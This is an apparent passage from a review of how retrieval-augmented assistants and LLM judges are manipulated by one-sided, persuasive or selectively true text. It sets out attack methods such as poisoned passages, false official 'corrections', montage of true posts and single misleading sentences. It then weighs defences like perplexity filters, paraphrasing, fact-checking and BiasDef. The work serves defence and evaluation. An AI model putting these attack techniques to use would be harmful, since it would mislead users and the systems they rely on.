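The researchers then told one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. The prompt weakened some techniques, including appeals to pity and to the grader's past judgements, but not appeals to effort or to the grader's identity as a logical model. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the model worked the persuasive language into its justification. Larger models weren't consistently safer without such prompts. Llama 3.1 70B gave inflated scores in more cases than the 8B version.

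Some critical-reading prompts could even favour Service B. Schuster and colleagues tried telling models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option before choosing. That is sensible advice when a civil registry contradicts a stranger. But Service B's page mentions security experts and Service A's doesn't, so a model looking for credible sources would find them on Service B's page. The prompt would also have to make the model check whether those experts had ever examined Service B, and nobody seems to have tested a prompt that does this.

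## What do perplexity filters and paraphrasing remove, and what do they leave?

Markers and warnings leave a page's wording unchanged, but two older defences, perplexity filters and paraphrasing, deal with it directly. Paraphrasing looks more promising against stylistic manipulation because it might remove loaded wording that no filter would detect.

### Perplexity and machine-optimised strings

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

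$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is $0.0001^{-1/4} = 10$, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If the four tokens of a garbled string have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would pass the phrase and reject the string. It would also pass Service B's ordinary marketing prose.

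Researchers adopted perplexity filters because attackers had begun using software to find token sequences that change a model's behaviour. These sequences often look like gibberish and tend to stop working if a few tokens change. Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filtering and paraphrasing against them in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces paraphrasing to computer vision, where a model encodes and reconstructs a manipulated image, which can destroy the manipulation.

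Random masking exploits the same fragility. The system replaces a random share of a document's tokens with a placeholder, scores several masked copies for relevance, and averages the scores. A string that depends on all its tokens should lose much of its effect.

A perplexity filter can miss even a garbled string if the rest of the page is normal. If a page has 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, adding ten tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 raises the page's perplexity only to about 14. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the string, but attackers can also make their strings more fluent. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack that limits perplexity while it searches for text the system will retrieve.

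Attack text can also have suspiciously low perplexity. Chen and colleagues found this in two kinds of attack text that a language model had written from scratch, probably because one language model can easily predict another's prose. A filter could also reject text with low perplexity, but it would then reject honest pages written with a language model.

### One-sided arguments that the system retrieves more often

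*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these defences on text that is much closer to selective truth. The attacker wants a retrieval system's answers to many related questions to favour one side of a controversy, such as whether binge-watching is good for people. The attacker doesn't have to invent anything, only find passages that already argue for that side and alter them so that the system retrieves them more often.

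The passages covered more than 80 topics and came from ProCon, the website of human-written arguments that Triedman and Shmatikov also used. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions that a user might ask. The researchers chose the five passages on the favoured side that were least relevant to those questions, which made the attack harder. A language model then edited each passage to cover more of the points in the questions, and software added a short machine-optimised string.

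The altered passages contain no instruction. Gong and colleagues didn't check whether the arguments or the added sentences were true. The string is an explicit trigger, so the attack doesn't rely on selective truth alone.

The test system retrieved three passages and answered with a small Llama or Qwen model. A larger model rated the stance of each answer as 0 for opposed, 1 for neutral or 2 for supportive. With Contriever as the retriever, the attack changed the rating by 0.48 to 0.50 on average. But the ratings varied by about 0.24 without an attack, so the net effect was about 0.25. The measure is rough because it ignores the direction of a change.

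The researchers also had 54 students use the system, half of them with the altered passages in its collection. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for people becoming vegetarian averaged 0.61 among students who used the altered version and 0.45 among the others. On colonising space, where the attack favoured the opposing side, support averaged 0.59 with the altered version and 0.76 without it.

Gong and colleagues then tried three defences:

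- **Perplexity filtering.** The scores of the altered passages overlapped heavily with those of the originals. A strict threshold would reject many honest passages, and a loose one would miss the attack. An older attack that relies more heavily on optimised text was easier to distinguish.
- **Random masking.** With less than 30% of the tokens masked, the attack still increased the favoured side's share of the top three results by more than 20 percentage points. Heavier masking weakened the attack but also made ordinary retrieval worse.
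- **Reranking.** A second retrieval model reordered the first one's results. This weakened the attack somewhat, because a string optimised against one model works less well on another.

Masking and reranking affect which passages the system retrieves, not how the model interprets them. They would do nothing about Service B's paragraph, which belongs in the results because the user asked about Service B.

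Another comparison shows how much of the attack would remain if a defence destroyed the string completely. The researchers ran it with only the readable edits, with only the string, and with both:

| Change to the passages | Favoured side's share of the top three | Net change in stance, Llama | Net change in stance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | – | – |
| Readable edits only | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
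| String only | 59.4% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Both | 70.2% | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The readable edits alone had about a quarter of the full effect on Llama and nearly half on Qwen. So even a perfect filter for odd strings would leave part of the attack in place. It would also leave the original one-sided passages, which can influence the answer whenever the system retrieves them.

### Rewording the question

Chen and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, had a similar aim with their FlippedRAG attack. It adds a machine-optimised string to real one-sided passages, which the researchers didn't check for accuracy. They counted an attack as successful if the answer's stance moved towards the attacker's side. By that measure, asking an unmanipulated system the same question twice produced a "success" in 7% to 10% of cases.

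They tested paraphrasing against FlippedRAG and three other attacks:

| Attack | Planted text | Success without paraphrasing | Success with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Real one-sided passages with an optimised string | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | One-sided text by a language model, with the user's question inserted | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| PAT | Real one-sided passages with an optimised string | 43.3% | 30.0% |
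| Disinformation | One-sided text by a language model | 40.0% | 20.0% |

The researchers paraphrased the user's question, with an instruction to avoid its original words, and left the planted passages unchanged. The defence works by making those passages a poorer match for the question, which explains how it could halve the success of the disinformation attack, even though that attack contains no string that rewording would break. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a system rewrites the manipulated text itself, so we can't conclude that rewriting removes between a quarter and a half of that text's influence.

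Chen and colleagues paraphrased questions because they considered it impractical to rewrite a large collection of documents. A system could instead rewrite only the three passages it retrieves for each question. This would take far less work, but a manipulated passage could already have displaced an honest one during retrieval.

The researchers also tried two checks from web-spam detection that look for pages stuffed with search terms. At one threshold, a spam score flagged 98.0% of the PoisonedRAG texts, 24.8% of the FlippedRAG texts and 7.2% of clean documents. Words from the question made up 18.4% of the PoisonedRAG texts, compared with 6.4% for FlippedRAG and 4.4% for clean documents. These checks work well against an attacker who pastes the question into a page. They would not flag Service B's page unless its owner repeated "backup" far more often than other vendors do.

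### Rewording the passages

In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the retrieved passages. Their attack plants text that makes a system give a wrong answer to a factual question, such as how many episodes a television season has. The text contains a false claim but no instruction. It presents the correct answer as an earlier record, then reports an invented correction. Zhao and colleagues expected models to resist a blunt contradiction more than an official-sounding update.

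They planted one document per question and tested 100 questions from each of three collections. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the system retrieved five passages. These are the success rates without and with paraphrasing:

| Attack | Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic hijacking | False claim presented as an official correction | 82% → 63% | 82% → 77% | 40% → 39% |
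| AuthChain | False claim with signs of institutional authority | 58% → 60% | 63% → 59% | 33% → 35% |
| CorruptRAG | False claim that the correct answer is out of date | 65% → 58% | 49% → 47% | 60% → 49% |
| PoisonedRAG | False claim | 34% → 37% | 33% → 38% | 14% → 16% |
| Prompt injection | Open command | 49% → 45% | 56% → 47% | 48% → 15% |

Each collection had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, paraphrasing clearly didn't neutralise the false claims. The largest drop for logic hijacking was 19 points, on Natural Questions, where the attack still succeeded on 63% of questions.

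Zhao and colleagues think logic hijacking still worked after paraphrasing because the rewritten passages kept the register of an official correction, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim, whatever its register. PoisonedRAG's passages don't claim that a record was corrected, yet paraphrasing didn't make them less successful either. AuthChain succeeded on 154 of the 300 questions both before and after paraphrasing, which suggests that signs of authority also remain after a rewrite, or at least that losing them barely weakened the attack.

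Paraphrasing greatly reduced the success of open commands only on MS MARCO, which is surprising because Zhao and colleagues write that it strips out anomalous imperative phrasing. A paraphrase can preserve a command just as it preserves a claim, because the command is part of the text's meaning.

### What a paraphrase has to keep

An ordinary paraphrase changes the words and keeps the meaning. This is a good defence against a string that works only in one exact form, but most of what makes Service B's page persuasive is part of its meaning. Here is one possible paraphrase of the paragraph:

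> Service B encrypts your data with AES-256, the industry standard. Specialists in security recommend regular off-site backups, and Service B runs one daily.

Almost every phrase is different, but the experts and the industry standard are still there. A text has several layers, and different kinds of rewriting affect different ones. The table gives predictions for Service B's paragraph, based on what each kind of rewriting has to preserve:

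| Layer | In Service B's paragraph | Ordinary paraphrase | Rewrite in neutral prose | List of bare claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "protects your files" | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Tone | Reassuring | May soften | Mostly goes | Goes |
| Signs of authority | Security experts, industry standard | Stay | Mostly stay | Stay as separate claims |
| Emphasis | Extra space for encryption and daily backups | Mostly stays | Weakens | Weakens |
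| Choice of facts | Nothing unfavourable | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Stance | In favour of B | Stays | Weakens | Remains only by implication |

Ordinary paraphrasing therefore reliably changes only the exact wording, which matters least to the manipulation. It might soften the tone, but a careful paraphraser would try to preserve it.

Paraphrasing cannot restore a missing fact. If Service B's page lists Service A's outage but omits B's own, a paraphrase of the page will omit it too. The same limit applies to epistemic bias injection, Wu and Saxena's attack that uses one-sided passages.

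### Neutral prose and bare claims

A developer could ask for more than a paraphrase. One option is to have a language model rewrite each page in neutral prose, without praise or sales language. Another is to have it extract the claims and discard the prose. For Service B's paragraph, the list would be:

1. Service B encrypts files with AES-256.
2. AES-256 is an industry standard.
3. Security experts consider regular off-site backups valuable.
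4. Service B makes an off-site backup every day.

The reassuring tone is gone, and it is now easier to see that the second and third claims aren't about Service B. But an assistant that compares this list with Service A's plain specifications would still find experts mentioned only in the list.

The experiments on ordinary rewording give only indirect evidence about these stronger variants, though some of it is encouraging. When Gong and colleagues let a language model edit one-sided passages without telling it to keep them one-sided, the passages became more neutral in sentiment and stance. A model asked to write neutrally might weaken the stance further. However, the researchers were studying how to build an attack and didn't measure whether this change alone made the system's answers more balanced.

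Removing adjectives may make little difference by itself. In Wan and colleagues' tests with models from 2023, a more objective tone did not make paragraphs more convincing.

Neutral rewriting could even help a manipulator. Neutral prose is usually formal, and false claims did better in Du and colleagues' formal phrasings and in Zhu and colleagues' paper-style documents. Rewriting a stranger's post in the style of an encyclopaedia also removes a sign that the source is weak. Heavy-handed sales copy can make a model less likely to accept a claim, as seemed to happen with Claude in Chu and Hou's tests, so a neutral rewrite might make the same claim more convincing.

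Reducing a passage to a list of bare claims may not stop an attack when the claims are false. In tests of logic hijacking on Natural Questions, with no defence, a passage that merely asserted the wrong answer succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 82% for one that gave the full account of a corrected record. A faithful extractor might also keep the story of the correction, because the earlier record and its correction are claims too.

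Extraction can also lose meaning that the user needs. "The service may restore files within an hour" and "the service restores files within an hour" are different promises, but a careless extractor could reduce both to the same claim. It could also separate a claim from its source or date. Removing every sign of authority would keep appeals to irrelevant experts from swaying the assistant, but it would also hide a relevant security audit.

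A more selective method would put both services into one table, with a row for each property the user cares about. The two services' entries would be identical, and the general statements about experts and standards would disappear because they don't describe a difference between the services. This would remove nearly all the manipulation from Service B's page. But somebody has to choose the rows, and a table without a row for outages would hide them as effectively as a vendor's page. Such a table would also be much harder to design for a contested political question than for a product with standard specifications.

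Rewriting every answer in one style before an LLM judge grades it would remove the emojis and formatting that BITE exploits. It would also make badly written answers clearer, which is a problem if the judge is supposed to reward clarity.

All these methods take extra time and computing. A system that retrieves five passages needs up to five more model calls per question, or one long call that rewrites them together. It can store rewritten versions of popular pages, but it has to redo them whenever the pages change. The rewriting model also processes the untrusted text, so a command on the page could target that model before the assistant receives anything.

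A direct test of neutral rewriting would give an assistant the two backup services' pages in four versions: the original wording, neutral prose, bare claims and a shared table. If the wording caused the preference for Service B, that preference should shrink as the rewriting removes more of the wording. The test would also need pairs in which one service really is better, because a rewrite that hid differences between the services would make the assistant's recommendations look balanced too.

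## Can fact-checking catch text in which every statement is true?

Most automated fact-checking also begins by splitting a passage into bare claims. Discarding passages whose claims fail the check is a sensible defence against an invented clinical trial or a false refund record, but it doesn't catch manipulation through style or selective use of true statements, because neither involves a false claim.

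### Checking one sentence at a time

Wu and Saxena tested their one-sided passages with WikiCheck, a tool that uses Wikipedia as its reference. They split each passage into sentences, and the tool gave every sentence one of three labels. "Supports" means that the reference backs the sentence, and "refutes" means that it contradicts it. "Not enough info" covers everything else, including sentences that make no checkable claim. If a passage has $S$ supported sentences and $R$ refuted ones, its support ratio is

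$$\frac{S}{S+R}.$$

A passage with six supported sentences, two refuted ones and twelve unsettled ones has a ratio of 0.75. The twelve unsettled sentences don't count.

Service B's paragraph would do well on this test. At worst, the tool would label the claim about the company's own daily backups "not enough info".

*SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of logic-based checkers, describes a stricter checker called VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and uses a solver for the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while competing methods accepted between 6 and 92. But according to the survey, even a logically sound claim can mislead, because a reader may infer more than the premises support. Splitting a text into separate claims can make this worse, since each claim may stay true while the implication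 that connected them is lost before checking.

Suppose a page says that Service A changed its software in March, and then that some customers lost files that month. A checker could confirm both sentences. Most readers would conclude that the new software lost the files, which neither sentence states. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests automated evaluators for this weakness. A language model rewrites accurate summaries of television episodes and books so that the individual claims stay correct but the overall story is wrong.

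### Paltering

Psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies it in negotiations. In one example, a recruiter has interviewed ten candidates and found only one, Claire, who can do the job. While negotiating her pay, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but they give Claire the false impression that the recruiter has good alternatives.

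Rogers and colleagues distinguish paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is passive. If Claire remarked that there must be many other qualified candidates and the recruiter said nothing, that would be a lie by omission. Applied to a backup service that had an outage last month, the distinction looks like this:

| Form of deception | What the vendor does | Is the statement true? |
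|---|---|---|
| Lying by commission | Claims that the service has never had an outage | No |
| Lying by omission | Says nothing when a customer assumes there have been no outages | There is no statement |
| Paltering | Answers a question about outages by saying that every backup this week ran on time | Yes |

Paltering works because people expect a speaker's statements to be relevant and informative. Claire assumes the recruiter mentioned the other applicants for a reason. Similarly, an assistant that reads about security experts on Service B's page may treat them as a reason to choose Service B.

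Rogers and colleagues found that negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied, and better than those who told the truth, although they also risked ending up with no deal. The palterers defended themselves by saying their statements were true, but the people they had misled judged paltering almost as harshly as lying once they found out. A sentence-level fact-checker uses the same standard as the palterers, because it checks only whether each statement is true.

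### Filling the results with one side

In their main test of epistemic bias injection, Wu and Saxena used 452 open questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, they added one, five or ten passages that favoured the same side. The system retrieved five passages, and one of three models (Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model or GPT-4.1) wrote an answer from them. They prompted the model to think critically about the passages.

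To measure which side a text takes, they used its embedding, the vector that an encoder produces for it. They took several passages with different opinions on the same question, computed their embeddings, and found the direction in which those embeddings differ most. If the rows of the matrix $\mathbf{E}$ are the embeddings, this direction is

$$\mathbf{u} = \underset{\|\mathbf{v}\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \text{Var}(\mathbf{E}\mathbf{v}).$$

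Since the passages share a topic and differ in opinion, the direction should correspond to the main axis of disagreement. The polarisation score of any passage $d$ is the position of its embedding $E(d)$ along that axis:

$$PS(d) = \mathbf{u}^\top E(d).$$

If embeddings had only two numbers, and the sample passages differed almost entirely in the first, the axis would be roughly $(1, 0)$. A passage with the embedding $(0.4, 0.3)$ would score 0.4 and one with $(-0.5, 0.3)$ would score −0.5, so the two are on opposite sides.

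Wu and Saxena compared the score with GPT-5.2's ratings of 350 passages on 50 questions, from strongly opposed to strongly supportive. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean the score and the ratings put the passages in the same order. This is good evidence that the score tracks stance as a language model rates it. But the method depends on the sample passages. If they differed more in subject matter than in opinion, the axis would measure subject matter.

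The effect of the attack on an answer is the change in its score. If $a$ is the answer without the planted passages and $a'$ the answer with them, the bias is

$$B = PS(a') - PS(a).$$

Without an attack, the answers scored about the same as the passages behind them, so the models mostly reproduced the balance of the retrieved text. Planting passages in the collection moved both the retrieved text and the answers towards the attacker's side, and planting more moved them further. All three models shifted by comparable amounts, so neither the larger models nor the instruction to think critically gave much protection. These shifts occurred partly because the undefended system lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant honest passages it would otherwise have retrieved, depending on how many passages were planted.

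The score has no natural unit, so these shifts don't show how many answers switched from one position to the other. The effect was smaller on two other collections with narrower questions. An attacker can find plenty of accurate material for either side of a dispute over carbon rules, but much less for a question with one accepted answer.

WikiCheck scored the planted passages higher than the honest ones. Among the sentences it labeled either supported or refuted, it supported 73% in the passages pushing answers one way along the axis, 79% in those pushing the other way, and 63% in the honest passages. It couldn't label about 70% of the sentences in each group, so it refuted roughly seven or eight of every 100 sentences in the planted passages and eleven in the honest ones. A filter that discarded passages for containing refuted sentences would tend to discard honest passages first.

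The checker was also unreliable. It uses Wikipedia as its reference, yet it refuted more than a third of the sentences it could settle in the honest passages, which came from Wikipedia. Wu and Saxena attribute this partly to sentences that look false out of context and partly to errors by the checker.

The results also don't establish that the planted passages were true, since most of their sentences went unchecked. Wu and Saxena write that they explicitly instructed the model that wrote the passages to be factually correct, but the instruction they print asks for a persuasive article with a matching viewpoint and tone, and doesn't mention accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided text can pass a sentence-level checker, but it isn't a clean test of one-sided text that is entirely true.

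### A false story from true posts

Generative Montage, an attack described by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, has a stricter rule about truth and a more harmful aim. The attacker may use only true fragments, and the reader should end up believing something false. The name comes from film editing, in which viewers connect shots because an editor has placed them side by side. If $H_r$ is the real explanation of some events, $H_f$ a false one and $\vec{S}$ the sequence of fragments, the attack succeeds when the reader finds the false explanation more probable:

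$$P(H_f \mid \vec{S}) > P(H_r \mid \vec{S}).$$

The researchers used real tweets about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. They took the fragments from tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as true or as not being rumours, and the conclusions from false or unverified rumours. A team of language models selected, worded and ordered the fragments, and separate accounts posted them into a simulated feed. Another model, acting as a neutral analyst, read the feed, drew its own conclusions and then judged whether the rumour was true.

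In one case, the posts described a police officer on patrol near the magazine's offices who confronted the attackers. No post said he was the first person killed, but the analyst concluded that he was. In fact, the journalists inside the building had died first.

Across 14 models, the analyst accepted the rumour in an average of 74.4% of trials with commercial models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more susceptible because the model does more to connect unrelated facts. However, their evidence comes from small open-weight models, and the stronger commercial models accepted the rumour less often. The rate fell from 85.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 65.9% for the full GPT-4.1, and from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest of all.

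The main results don't include a run in which the analyst read an ordinary feed, so some of these rumours might have seemed believable anyway. A smaller experiment on the *Charlie Hebdo* tweets suggests this can't explain most of the effect. When a single model prepared the posts instead of the team, the success rate was 26.8%, compared with 77.0% for the full method. Leaving out the step that ordered the posts lowered the success rate by only 7.3 points, so the choice and wording of the fragments mattered more than their order.

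The posts' wording is also the weakest point in the claim that they are true. The attacking models could use ambiguity and generalisation as long as another language model judged that each fragment still matched the original tweets, so some posts may have drifted from accurate reporting towards insinuation.

### One true sentence

In a later experiment, the same group needed to add only one sentence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models either a medical abstract with a research question or computer code that might have a security flaw. They kept the original text complete and added a sentence that the text supports. The added sentence qualifies a warrant, which is the unstated reason a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, but it doesn't state a conclusion itself.

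In one example, the code had a flaw that could let an attacker insert a malicious script into a web page. GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial OpenAI model, correctly classified the code as vulnerable. The researchers then added an accurate analyst's note that one operation stayed within its allotted memory. Memory limits have nothing to do with script injection, but the model changed its classification to safe and reported 98% confidence.

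If the added sentence follows from the source, it contains no new information, and an ideal reader would ignore it. Hu and colleagues use a simple model to explain how it could still change an answer. Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by a margin $\gamma$, and one warrant contributes $d$ to that lead. If the sentence weakens the warrant by a fraction $t$, the remaining lead is

$$h(t) = \gamma - d\,t.$$

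With a lead of 0.2 and a contribution of 0.5, weakening the warrant by more than 40% reverses the answer. The formula illustrates the idea, and the researchers didn't measure these quantities inside the models.

They tested 18 models on 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 pieces of code, counting only the cases that a model had first answered correctly. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to ten candidate sentences per case, and the researchers tried them one at a time. These are the average shares of correct answers that the sentences overturned:

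| Models | Medical, first sentence | Medical, best of ten | Code, first sentence | Code, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight commercial | 18.6% | 57.8% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Ten open-weight | 25.8% | 66.8% | 60.4% | 93.1% |

The best-of-ten rates, averaged over the two tasks, are 54.9% for commercial models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. These rates are for an attacker who can see the model's answers and keep trying. When the attacking model had to pick one sentence without seeing any answers, it overturned 26.8% of the correct medical answers and 20.5% of the correct code verdicts from GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on the medical task.

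The 80.0% figure overstates how easily a single sentence can overturn a well-founded judgement. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, and the open-weight models classified only 54.4% of the samples correctly, barely better than guessing. Many of their correct verdicts must therefore have been lucky guesses, which are easy to reverse. The medical task allowed the answers yes, no and maybe, so a model that moved from "yes" to "maybe" after reading a valid caveat counted as misled, even where a cautious doctor might have done the same.

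Comparing misleading sentences with neutral ones helps separate manipulation from instability in the model's answers. On 100 cases per task, with three attempts each, the misleading sentences overturned 55% of GPT-5.6-luna's correct medical answers, while sentences that only restated a detail from the same part of the abstract overturned 11%. This is good evidence that a true qualification can mislead a model. For code, the figures were 37% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the effect there may come from drawing attention to a detail, or from answers that vary between runs.

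Hu and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-luna audit the added sentences in two ways. As a source checker, it checked whether the original text supported a sentence. As a blind detector, it read the whole input and could flag one part as suspicious. The first and third rows of the table cover only sentences that had misled GPT-5.6-luna, while the other two rows cover all the sentences chosen without feedback.

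| Sentences audited | Unsupported by the source | Identified by the detector | Supported and not identified | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, with feedback | 11.9% | 7.5% | 83.1% | 25.6% |
| Medical, without feedback | 8.4% | 6.1% | 87.7% | 24.2% |
| Code, with feedback | 4.2% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 2.2% |
| Code, without feedback | 2.6% | 6.7% | 92.1% | 1.9% |

Between 83.1% and 92.1% of the sentences therefore passed both checks. The detector was unreliable on medical texts because it flagged about a quarter of the clean abstracts and rarely found the added sentence.

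The same model wrote the sentences and checked them against the source, and it could accept reasonable interpretations of the text as well as explicit statements. A stricter checker might have rejected more of them. The detector was prompted to do a routine consistency check that excluded study quality and incomplete reporting, so it wasn't looking for sentences given too much weight. As with GPT-4o-mini and the CorruptRAG passages, part of the miss rate comes from the question the researchers asked.

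### Is an omission a kind of falsehood?

Professional fact-checkers also consider what a statement leaves out. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) lists the ratings of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, where a statement is "True" only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing. A partly accurate statement that leaves out important details is "Half True", and one that ignores critical facts can be "Mostly False". By this standard, a checker that knew enough could rate selective truth as partly false.

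Researchers have tried to automate this judgement. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census. The claim leaves out that the government would supply them. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes a system that compares a news item with other coverage of the same events. A language model judges what the item left out and suggests why, and the system uses the result to help decide whether the item is misinformation.

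This approach could catch the version of the backup page that leaves out Service B's own outage, but the checker would have to search for and find an independent report of that outage. If it relied on the passages the assistant had already retrieved, an attacker could have crowded the report out of them, as in epistemic bias injection.

Finding an omission is difficult even when a checker knows what to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models on AI-written clinical notes, some of which lacked a fact they should have contained. The models classified each fact as present, partly present or absent. When only "absent" counted against a note, they caught 46.9% of the omissions in an exploratory test but only 22.9% of 131 new ones, and they wrongly flagged 8.5% of the complete notes. This was one of several scoring methods, used for diagnosis and not recommended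 as a detector.

A clinical note has a fairly clear purpose, which helps determine what belongs in it. Every web page leaves out almost everything, so a checker also needs a rule for which omissions matter. An outage clearly matters to somebody choosing a backup service, but people on opposite sides of a question about carbon rules would list different essential facts. Wu and Saxena avoid defining a neutral answer by measuring how far the planted passages move the system's answer from its usual one. A checker given only the final set of passages can't make that comparison, although their defence, BiasDef, looks for skewed stances among the retrieved passages.

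The objection also doesn't cover cases where nothing is missing. In the one-relation experiment, the models had the complete abstract or code and still changed their answers. In the Generative Montage experiment, a judge model saw the full feed along with the analysts' reports and still accepted the false conclusion more than half the time. That judge was a small open-weight model, and the reports argued for the false conclusion, so a stronger judge without those reports might do better.

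Service B's original paragraph is similar because the matching facts about Service A are on a page the assistant has already read. A checker would have to examine the step from "experts value off-site backups" to "choose Service B".

Hu and colleagues propose a check of this kind but haven't tested it. It would assess whether the source supports a new sentence and, separately, whether the complete evidence justifies changing the answer. They also suggest testing it on sentences that *should* change the answer, since a checker could otherwise score well by always keeping the first answer.

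## Can a detector learn to recognise manipulation itself?

Most of the detectors described so far missed manipulative text because they checked for something else, such as commands or false statements. Several research groups have tried to build detectors that look for manipulation itself, and some of their results are encouraging.

### Comparing stance with relevance

Wu and Saxena designed a defence called BiasDef against their own one-sided passages. It uses their polarisation score, which places a passage along the main axis of disagreement on a question. The planted passages have to match the question closely, or the system won't retrieve them, and they all have to lean the same way. The passages most similar to the question should therefore lean differently from the less similar ones, and BiasDef relies on that difference.

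The defence works in five steps:

1. The system retrieves more passages than it needs. In the tests it retrieved 20 in order to give the model five.
2. BiasDef computes each passage's similarity to the question and its polarisation score.
3. It tries many cut-offs $t$ on the similarity scale. For each one, it compares the distribution of polarisation scores below the cut-off, $q_L$, with the distribution above it, $q_R$.
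4. It chooses the cut-off at which the two distributions differ most.
5. It discards every passage above that cut-off and gives the model the five most similar passages from the rest.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(q_L \,\|\, q_R) = \sum_y q_L(y)\log\frac{q_L(y)}{q_R(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If half the passages below the cut-off favour tighter carbon rules, compared with a tenth of those above it, the divergence is about 0.51. Moving the cut-off up would leave some planted passages in the lower group, and moving it down would put honest ones in the upper group. Either change would make the groups more alike and lower the divergence.

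On the Wikipedia-based questions, BiasDef reduced the average shift in the answers' polarisation scores by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3 8B, 6.3 for the DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. On the two collections with narrower questions, the factors were 4.9 and 2.5. For more than 70% of the Wikipedia questions, BiasDef left no planted passages among the five the model received. The planted passages contained no instructions, and Wu and Saxena meant them to be true.

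Two older methods that favour variety among the retrieved passages also kept out much of the planted text, but they lost 42% to 65% of the relevant honest passages that the undefended system found when nobody was attacking it. Under attack, BiasDef lost only 6% to 25% of those passages.

Wu and Saxena prove that BiasDef's cut-off perfectly separates planted passages from honest ones if every planted passage is more similar to the question than every honest one. A second theorem, for small samples, shows that the estimated cut-off gets closer to the right one as the number of passages grows and as the planted passages become more extreme. If the two groups overlap in similarity, some errors can remain however many passages there are. About 10% to 12% of the passages planted for the Wikipedia questions did not outrank every honest one.

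Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this problem. Milder passages are harder to detect, but they also change the system's answer less. Hiding among the honest passages would require knowing which ones the system holds, and Wu and Saxena assume the attacker doesn't. The first argument is convincing. The second is weaker for a system that searches the open web, because an attacker can run similar searches and read the results. Wu and Saxena tested BiasDef against their original attack, not against one adapted to defeat it.

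BiasDef also removes some of the most relevant honest passages when there is no attack, because it always sets a cut-off and discards everything above it. Recall, the share of relevant passages that reached the final five, fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

The researchers did not separately measure how often BiasDef discards honest sources that take one side, but the rate could be higher than for honest sources overall. One of their sample questions is whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The pages that address this most directly probably agree that it is, because the evidence supports that answer, while pages that mention the vaccine in passing may be more mixed. BiasDef could mistake this pattern for an attack and discard the best pages.

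The method also works poorly for the two backup services, because two pages are too few to compare distributions and every vendor's page favours the vendor's own product.

### A written policy against misleading text

Another approach is to describe manipulation in words and have a language model apply the description. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model with downloadable weights, classifies text according to a policy the developer writes.

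Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, used the 20-billion-parameter version against their own attack. In this attack, a language model first rewrites a misleading statement to include invented studies and statistics. The attacker then places the result in a chatbot's context, with instructions to use it whenever it is relevant to a question. The test texts therefore contained both disguised false claims and commands.

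With a policy written for this attack, the model flagged 80.5% of the attacked chatbots' answers and 1.4% of the normal ones. On two other collections, on social bias and hate speech, it flagged 76.8% and 72.3% of the attacked answers, with false-positive rates of 2.1% and 3.5%. Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o with a simpler prompt each caught at most 55%. Each check with the tailored policy took less than half a second and cost about a tenth of a cent.

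Some of the policy's rules could apply to text that contains no false statements. They cover one-sided claims presented as balanced, facts removed from their context, and emotional manipulation presented as objective truth. This makes the policy more promising than Llama Guard's list of harms or a request to look for instructions.

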